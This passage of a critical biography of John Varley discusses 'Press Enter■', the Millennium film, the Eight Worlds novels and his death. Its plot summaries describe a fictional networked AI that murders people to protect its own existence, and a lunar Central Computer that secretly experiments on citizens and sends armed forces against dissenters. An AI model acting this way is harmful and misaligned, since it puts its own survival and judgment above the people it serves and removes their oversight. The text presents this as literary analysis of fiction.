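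The last piece of evidence is that people who look too closely die. The system noticed Kluge, and he died. It then notices Foo, who tries to withdraw too late. She dies in hospital after putting her head in Kluge's microwave oven, and an obviously false suicide note appears on her T-shirt. The parallel with Kluge's death makes the system a suspect, where before there was only a theory about networks. A blog post on the story, *"PRESS ENTER []" by John Varley* (2015), describes the killer as a new-born artificial intelligence that murders to protect its existence and would have no reason to share human morals.

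Victor tears out all the wiring in his house, along with anything else that could connect him to the outside world, and hides there alone.

#### What stays unexplained

The story leaves unclear what the entity is, when the network became a mind, and whether it is conscious or merely acts as if it were. It is also hard to see how computers could have killed Foo. The note looks like somebody else's work, but investigators find that she had rewired the oven herself to bypass its safety checks. Kluge had also broken into secretive government agencies, which had their own reasons to want him silent.

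Readers have only Victor's word for all this, and he is ill, frightened and grieving. According to the 2015 post, a first-person narrator might be unreliable, but Varley never really encourages readers to doubt Victor. That seems right. The killer is more frightening because readers don't know what it is, but the story would have been less frightening if they doubted there was a killer.

#### Foo's death

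"Press Enter■" made Haraway angry, although she was a sympathetic reader. She thought Foo and Victor's affair was one of the most sensitively written interracial relationships in print. In an earlier essay on cyborgs, beings that are part organism and part machine, she had named Varley, along with Joanna Russ, Octavia Butler and others, among the storytellers she called "theorists for cyborgs".

"Lisa Foo should not have been killed that way," Haraway wrote. Foo is proud of her body, including the breast implants that she says have made her happier than anything else she ever bought, and Varley destroys it in gruesome detail. Haraway considered a harsher reading of the whole story as a white man's fantasy that uses an Asian woman and then disposes of her, but decided that this was unfair to the subtlety of the writing. Still, she said she could not read the story without rewriting it. Besides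 the violence, she disliked the ending, which leaves Victor convinced that every connection is dangerous, because she believed people had to make new connections to change anything.

Her objection to the death is persuasive. The plot requires Foo's death to look like a false suicide, but it does not require so much physical detail. Her point about the ending is weaker, since Victor was already a recluse when the story began, and Varley does not have to share Victor's conclusion.

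#### The typewriter

Varley wrote "Press Enter■" on an IBM Correcting Selectric, an electric typewriter he considered the finest ever made. The black square in the title represents a computer's cursor. He tried unsuccessfully to get publishers to print it whenever they mentioned the story, and by 2019 he thought the symbol had become dated.

Thomcat (2021), in *Press Enter []*, a reader review on the site Worlds Without End, states that Varley knew very little about computers when he wrote the story, but gives no source. Varley doesn't mention computers in his general introduction to *The John Varley Reader*, and in his 2019 essay he says only that he used a typewriter, which tells us little about what he knew. Plenty of people who understood computers still used typewriters in 1984, and Varley preferred his long afterwards because it had no internet to distract him.

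He did not present the story as a forecast in that essay either, writing that he had no idea what 2101 would bring and that his predictions would be good for a laugh.

Reviewers disagree about how well the story's technology has aged. According to the 2015 post, Orson Scott Card praised the story as believable, while the editor Jonathan Strahan, writing about fifteen years later, thought it had dated badly. The post supports Strahan's view, because a mention of 8-bit computers makes it harder to believe in an artificial intelligence. Danielson, who owned a Commodore 64 in 1984, enjoyed the floppy disks and modems and said the story now reads like historical fiction. Hooper called it nostalgic rather than dated and found its discussions of computers and the brain still current.

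### Innovation and awards

"Press Enter■" won the Hugo, the Nebula and the Locus Award for best novella in 1985, and Japan's Seiun Award for translated short fiction in 1987. Terry Carr, Gardner Dozois and Donald A. Wollheim each reprinted it in their best-of-the-year anthologies. *Blue Champagne*, the 1986 collection that contains it, won another Locus Award in 1987.

Clute judges Varley's work of the 1980s less innovative than people had hoped, though he concedes that they may have expected too much. He finds the stories in *Blue Champagne* as skilful as the earlier ones, but thinks Varley was somewhat less willing to explore dangerous ground in them.

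Varley's awards are consistent with Clute's view, because voters compare a story with others from the same year, whereas Clute was comparing Varley with his younger self. There is even some support for Clute in the ballots, which include stories by other writers who were trying new things. "Blue Champagne" competed for the Hugo with Vernor Vinge's "True Names", a novella about hackers in a computer network. "The Pusher" was on the same Nebula ballot as William Gibson's "Johnny Mnemonic", which Varley later called one of the stories that opened up new ground. In 2019 Varley could no longer remember the plot of "Beatnik Bayou" (1980), an Eight Worlds novelette that had been a finalist for both the Hugo and the Nebula.

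"Press Enter■" is the best argument for the opposing view. Worlds Without End's *Press Enter []* calls it one of the earliest science-fiction stories to use the language of personal computers and hackers, and credits it with helping to prepare the way for Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The story is unlikely to have influenced *Neuromancer* much, since both came out in the same year. The 2015 post points out that the murderous computer was not a new idea, as Ellison had already written about an all-powerful one in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Varley's version hides in an ordinary network and can reach its victims at home.

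Clute is probably right that Varley had fewer startling ideas in the 1980s. But in 2019 Varley wrote that the two stories that beat his for Hugos in 1978 had a depth of feeling that his own lacked. Foo and Victor have that depth, and much of Haraway's anger comes from how much she cared about Foo.

Varley won no Hugos or Nebulas after 1985. The Science Fiction Awards Database lists three Hugos from fifteen nominations and two Nebulas from nine, and the SF Encyclopedia lists the same wins. Counts of his Locus Awards differ. The encyclopedia lists nine between 1979 and 1987, and the database lists those nine and a tenth, for *The John Varley Reader* in 2005. Leaving out the 2005 award and adding a special award for placing four novelettes from 1976 in the top ten of a single poll also gives ten. The database shows that the four came third, fourth, ninth and tenth but does not record an award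 for it. Varley therefore won ten regular Locus Awards, or eleven with the special one.

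## Film work, later novels and last years, 1979–2025

Varley's work in Hollywood began with "Air Raid", a story that was nominated for a Hugo in 1978 but did not win. He had published it in *Asimov's* in spring 1977 under the pseudonym Herb Boehm. He attended the first meeting about a film version in 1979 and published a novel called *Millennium* in 1983. The film, also called *Millennium*, was released in August 1989.

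### "Air Raid" and *Millennium*

In all three versions, people from a ruined future raid airliners that are about to crash. War and pollution have damaged their genes beyond repair, and they need healthy people to start the human race again. Taking someone from the past would normally change history, but these passengers would have died anyway. In the novel, the raiders disguise themselves as flight attendants and come aboard through a time gate in the toilet. They push the passengers through the gate and leave manufactured corpses, already burned, for the investigators to find.

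The novel and the film add a plot in which a raider loses a stun weapon on one of the planes. If anybody in the twentieth century works out what it is, the raiders' future may never come about. Bill Smith, an air-crash investigator, becomes suspicious. In the film he finds watches running backwards and a cockpit recording in which a crew member says, before the crash, that the passengers are dead and burned. Louise Baltimore, a time traveller, goes back to distract him and becomes his lover. A physicist whose work will make time travel possible then dies while handling a lost weapon. His death makes the raids impossible, and the contradiction sets off a "timequake" that destroys Baltimore's world. She and Smith escape into a still more distant future.

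#### Six drafts or nine

Varley had never seen a screenplay when the discussions about "Air Raid" began. He recalled in 2016 that he suggested himself as the writer several times, as loudly as he could, but the producers hired someone else, whose script kept very little of the story and horrified everyone. Meanwhile, Varley taught himself by reading scripts such as *The Godfather* a page at a time and then watching the same scenes on video. In four days, with hardly any sleep, he turned "The Phantom of Kansas" into a two-hour screenplay. When the producers next looked for a famous screenwriter and Waldo Salt turned them down, Varley had that screenplay to show them, and he was also cheaper.

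Varley's first director was Douglas Trumbull, a visual-effects specialist who had made *Silent Running*. In his website review of Trumbull's film *Brainstorm*, Varley wrote that he and Trumbull spent about a year on several drafts. Trumbull thought of the title and, according to the fantastic-cinema site Moria's review of *Millennium* (1989), hoped to cast Paul Newman and Jane Fonda.

Trumbull was directing *Brainstorm* for MGM at the same time. In 1981 its star, Natalie Wood, drowned after finishing almost all her major scenes. Trumbull said he could finish the film without her, but MGM was short of money and calculated that it would profit from the insurance if it abandoned the film. Trumbull went to Lloyd's of London, which agreed to finance the rest because a finished film would reduce its losses. *Brainstorm* came out in 1983, but MGM wanted nothing more to do with Trumbull. It put *Millennium*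 into turnaround, which Varley called the first time *Millennium* died. Another studio could then take the project over.

Accounts of the following years differ. In a 1992 interview quoted on his web page *Millennium*, Varley said that he wrote the script six times and worked with four directors, each of whom had new ideas. In 2016 he remembered eight or nine rewrites. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it dates from only three years after the film came out, although he may have been counting complete versions in 1992 and smaller revisions later. Moria names Randal Kleiser, the director of *Grease*, and Richard Rush as Trumbull's successors. Counting Trumbull and Michael Anderson, who finally shot the film, that makes four directors. Another list, attributed to *The John Varley Reader*, omits Kleiser and adds Alvin Rakoff and Phillip Borsos, which makes five.

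#### The book and the film

Varley published the novel while the film was stalled. The SF Encyclopedia calls it a novelisation, and the reviewer Christian Sauvé notes on his website that it carries a credit to MGM/UA. It evidently grew out of the screenplay. The finished film was still six years away, so Michael Swanwick, on Flogging Babel, must be mistaken in treating the novel as Varley's comment on it. Smith and Baltimore take turns telling the story, as if giving evidence, and Varley took almost all the chapter titles from earlier time-travel fiction. The novel was a finalist for the Hugo and the Philip K. Dick Award. John Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia, ranks it with Varley's best work and calls it "smoothly muscled, manipulative and ruthless".

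Sauvé, who reread the novel after watching the film again, found that the two have largely the same plot. The film lost explanation and character, however. Moria complains that it explains little about the polluted future or the reasons for the raids, and that trained time travellers have to ask one another what temporal censorship is. In the book Baltimore has lost a leg, wears an artificial skin and has some distasteful habits, whereas Cheryl Ladd plays her as a glamorous stranger. Sherman is a sex robot in the book, and an aside on the last page suggests he may be God. In the film he jokes about his mother being a cash register. The SF Encyclopedia's film entry, *Millennium*, notes that a single set represents the future and supposes that somebody cut Varley's screenplay heavily.

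Critics disagree about the film's most unusual device, showing events first from Smith's point of view and then again from Baltimore's. Moria admired the device and blamed the two leads for the film's failure. Sauvé thought the repetition stopped the story for twenty minutes. His complaint is stronger because viewers already know by then who Baltimore is and how the scenes will end.

Varley was harsher than any of them. In a mock review on his website, also called *Millennium*, he wrote, "What a disaster." He said he had always enjoyed stories by "this John Varley dude", who should perhaps stick to prose, and that, judging by the credits, he had nobody else to blame. In his 1992 statement he was easier on himself, saying that each director had brought some improvements but something was lost every time, and that much of the original vision was gone before shooting began.

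### Other adaptations

"Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" (1976) is an Eight Worlds story about a holiday that goes wrong. In the television version, Raul Julia plays Fingal, a bored programmer whose employer sends his mind on a rest cure in the body of a baboon. The staff mislay his own body, so his mind has to wait inside the company's computer, where he builds a world out of the film *Casablanca*. The production was shot on videotape in Toronto in 1983 and shown in Canada in 1984 and the United States in 1985, so sources give three different dates for it. Some newspaper critics enjoyed it, but James Nicoll, in Reactor, called it "a complete dog's breakfast", and the comedy series *Mystery Science Theater 3000* mocked it in 1997.

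In 1998 the anthology series *Welcome to Paradox* adapted "Options" and "Blue Champagne". SFWA counts four screen versions of Varley's work: *Overdrawn*, *Millennium* and these two episodes. There may be a fifth. In *An Interview with John Varley, Author of the Recently Released Irontown Blues* (2018), Varley told Kermit Woodall that somebody had filmed "Press Enter■" years earlier, but that the film had never played anywhere and he had never seen it. Woodall searched a film database and found only an unrelated film with the same name.

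Varley never sold the screenplay that had got him his job. At least three companies optioned "The Phantom of Kansas", developed it for a couple of years and gave up. In 2016 he put the script on his website, hoping a reader might know somebody in the film business.

### Two claims about the Hollywood years

Varley continued to publish fiction during his Hollywood years. Besides the two novels of 1983 and 1984, the *Bibliography* on his website lists two stories from 1984, two from 1986, one from 1988 and one from 1989. The long gap was between novels, with eight years separating *Demon* (1984) and *Steel Beach* (1992). These dates contradict the ten-year break from fiction that *Locus* reported in its 2004 interview, which has become a standard part of his biography. The ten-year figure does match the time it took to make the film *Millennium*. In *John Varley (1947-2025), Hugo and Nebula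 Award-winning Science Fiction Author*, Richard Wolinsky, who interviewed Varley on the *Steel Beach* tour, more plausibly estimates that he spent seven years in Hollywood.

Varley wrote far less fiction in the 1980s. The same bibliography lists eighteen stories from the 1970s and only eight from the 1980s, or nine with "Beatnik Bayou", which it misdates. He told *Locus* that he worked on five or six screenplays. He was excited at the time and earned good money, but eventually he couldn't work on any more. Wolinsky writes that Varley had finished with Hollywood by July 1992. In 2004, though, Varley spoke of the time he had wasted there over the past twenty years, and he had recently been trying to think of ideas for films.

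Nicoll makes the other claim, that Hollywood turned an optimistic writer into a pessimist. His evidence is the darkness of *Demon* and of the three late Eight Worlds novels. *Demon* came out five years before the film, so the finished film cannot have darkened it, although the trouble at MGM might have. But Varley was writing grim fiction before he had met any producers. "Air Raid" imagines a poisoned and dying human race, and the Anna Louise Bach stories were deliberately grim. When the science-fiction website io9 asked him in 2008 about his later pessimism, he gave another reason for it. He talked about the government's response to Hurricane Katrina and wondered what in the previous seven years could have made him optimistic. Varley certainly lost time to Hollywood, but its effect on his outlook is much harder to show.

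### *Steel Beach* and the Central Computer

*Steel Beach* (1992) returned to the Moon of the Eight Worlds, about two centuries after the Invasion. Its first line is a salesman's prediction that "in five years, the penis will be obsolete". The narrator, Hildy Johnson, is a newspaper reporter who changes sex halfway through the book. The Moon's inhabitants have solved every problem of survival, but many of them are miserable. They pay to watch slash boxing, a mixture of boxing and knife fighting. Hildy has attempted suicide several times.

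In *Steel Beach*, the Central Computer, which was gentle in "The Phantom of Kansas", has become the Moon's government, court and source of information, and a personal friend to every citizen. This makes life easy, but nobody can overrule the computer. Hildy discovers that it has been secretly experimenting on people and trying to clone the dead, which would make suicide pointless.

Hildy also meets a group of people who have learned to live on the Moon's surface without spacesuits. They are hiding from the Central Computer, partly to keep their invention secret and partly to escape its experiments. The computer sends an armed force to eliminate them. The raid fails, and the computer begins to malfunction, a breakdown that the later books call the Big Glitch. It endangers the entire population, which depends on artificial life support.

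*Steel Beach* was a Hugo finalist, and Clute calls it important. He explains the title as an image of evolution in which humanity is like a lungfish gasping on a beach, but the beach is steel and nature is dead. He admires Varley's technical control but thinks the story lacks urgency and its best episodes are beside the point. He also detects an underlying hope that engineers may yet find a way out, which counts against Nicoll's view that the book came from disillusionment. Sauvé bought it in 1994 without knowing Varley's work, and it remained one of his favourite novels, although he too found the structure weak.

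Swanwick thought Varley came back as good a writer as ever, but that his ideas were no longer new because William Gibson, Neal Stephenson and others had advanced the field. *Steel Beach* partly supports this view. Its sex changes, clones and imitation landscapes all come from Varley's stories of the 1970s, but the breakdown of the Central Computer does not, and it calls into question the comfort those stories took for granted.

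### *The Golden Globe* and *Irontown Blues*

Varley's next novel, *The Golden Globe* (1998), is about Kenneth "Sparky" Valentine, an actor, former child star and confidence trickster who travels across the solar system to reach the Moon in time to play King Lear. He first appears in a bawdy *Romeo and Juliet*, playing both Mercutio and Juliet. An assassin from Charon, Pluto's moon, is following him, and the police want to know how his father died. Flashbacks show how monstrous his father was. Clute considers the novel less significant than *Steel Beach*. Sauvé called it a shaggy-dog story and one of the best science-fiction books of its year.

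*The Golden Globe* won the 1999 Prometheus Award, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to fiction about liberty. Varley told Woodall that he agreed with libertarians up to a point, after which they would propose something "totally Looney Tunes".

The third book, about a detective, took another twenty years. In 2004 Varley told *Locus* that it would end with characters from all three novels leaving on the same starship because the outlook for humanity was so bad. Four years later he told io9 that he had not written it because he didn't yet know what was going to happen. *Irontown Blues* appeared in 2018. Its detective, Christopher Bach, is the son of Anna Louise Bach and a former policeman traumatised by the Big Glitch. He models himself on the private detectives of old films, although hardly anyone on the Moon needs one. His dog Sherlock, who has artificially enhanced intelligence,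 narrates part of the book. Varley said that Sherlock quickly became its most interesting character and made him laugh a lot as he wrote.

These novels contradict the earlier stories in places. Nicoll explains that Varley did not want to look through his old notes. Varley also did not explore the expulsion from the solar system that ends *The Ophiuchi Hotline*, and told Woodall that he seemed to have run dry on that idea.

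### Disasters and home-made spaceships

The Big Glitch anticipated a fear that Varley described to *Locus* in 2004. He worried about "the whole system" crashing, because electricity and communications had become so intricate and vulnerable at so many points. By his figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had cost the terrorists about $400,000 and the United States well over a hundred billion. He then imagined a starship whose crew had died on the way home from Alpha Centauri. If its navigation system could still find the Earth but not slow the ship, it would hit the planet at nearly the speed of light. He thought his next novel might explore the danger of that much power.

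That novel was *Red Lightning* (2006), in which an object moving at such a speed strikes the Earth and a giant wave destroys Florida. Varley first meant the wave to hit Indonesia, and had begun writing when a real tsunami struck there in December 2004. He had finished describing the collapse of social order in Florida when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. He told io9 that the first coincidence scared him, but the second made him feel vindicated, since Katrina was tiny beside his imaginary wave and social order had still broken down.

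*Red Lightning* is the second of four Thunder and Lightning novels. The series began much more cheerfully with *Red Thunder* (2003), in which Florida teenagers and a washed-up astronaut build a spaceship from spare parts. The astronaut's cousin Jubal, an inarticulate genius, has invented an almost magical source of power. The crew beats a Chinese expedition to Mars and rescues an American one. The book won the 2004 Endeavour Award, which honours writers from the Pacific Northwest. *Rolling Thunder* (2008) follows a young singer from Mars named Podkayne, after a Heinlein heroine, although Varley said he was paying tribute to all of Heinlein's novels for teenagers. *Dark Lightning* (2014) takes much of the cast towards the stars.

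Sauvé reviewed the first three books in the series and grew less patient with each one. He thought Varley had become an entertainer who offered familiar stories to readers raised on Heinlein, though he found it hard to stop reading. His criticism of the plots is fair, but the series also let Varley depict a flooded Florida in *Red Lightning*, which Sauvé considered the best part of that book. In 2009 Varley received the Robert A. Heinlein Award, a prize for writing that encourages the exploration of space.

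*Mammoth* (2005), one of two other standalone novels, started as an idea for a film, and Varley first called it *Fuzzy*. Explorers in northern Canada dig up a frozen mammoth and a man beside it with a time machine. A scientist gets the machine working and returns from the Ice Age with a herd of mammoths, most of which die on Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles. Sauvé judged it Varley's least remarkable book but enjoyed the stampede.

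*Slow Apocalypse* (2012) is Varley's most literal treatment of his fear of collapse. A scientist who wants to end American dependence on foreign oil releases an organism that solidifies petroleum, and it spreads around the world. A Los Angeles screenwriter has to keep his family alive without fuel and then through an enormous earthquake. In 2008 Varley had told Duke that he was working on a post-apocalyptic novel at his editor's suggestion, evidently this one. The online magazine Strange Horizons (2013) called the novel a run-of-the-mill thriller with a few outstanding scenes, and less inventive than the work that had made his name.

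### Illness and death

Varley published no more fiction after *Irontown Blues*. On 19 February 2021 he had a heart attack while inside a hospital scanner, and three days later surgeons performed a quadruple bypass. He caught COVID-19 despite being vaccinated, then developed pneumonia and heart failure. Varley described all this on his website in the same joking style as his memoirs. At the end of one hospital stay, doctors told him he had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which he blamed on more than fifty years of smoking a pack and a half a day. He thanked the readers who had sent money and announced that he would soon start rewriting *Gas Giant*, his rejected first novel, but he never published it.

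Varley died at home in Beaverton, Oregon, on 10 December 2025, aged 78. Amazing Stories' *John Varley 1947 – 2025* gave the cause as complications of lung disease and diabetes. A reader who commented on Swanwick's obituary of Varley had written to Varley a few months earlier to ask where he could find a copy of *Good-Bye, Robinson Crusoe*, Varley's 2013 collection. Varley replied that he was too weak to search through his old copies, but the email went into the reader's spam folder and he didn't find it until after Varley's death.

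Swanwick wrote on his blog that after Hollywood Varley was "only a very good science fiction writer", and that he mourned the earlier Varley. He was more generous in the tribute he gave SFWA, saying that even diminished, Varley was one of the greats. The novelist David Brin, a friend, made no such distinction. He called Varley "truly one of the greatest science fiction authors of all time" in *Locus*, as quoted in *R.I.P., John Varley, a cutting-edge Heinleinesque sf writer and Prometheus winner* (Grossberg, 2026). Nicoll advised new readers to start with the short stories and suggested that a publisher bring them all back into print.
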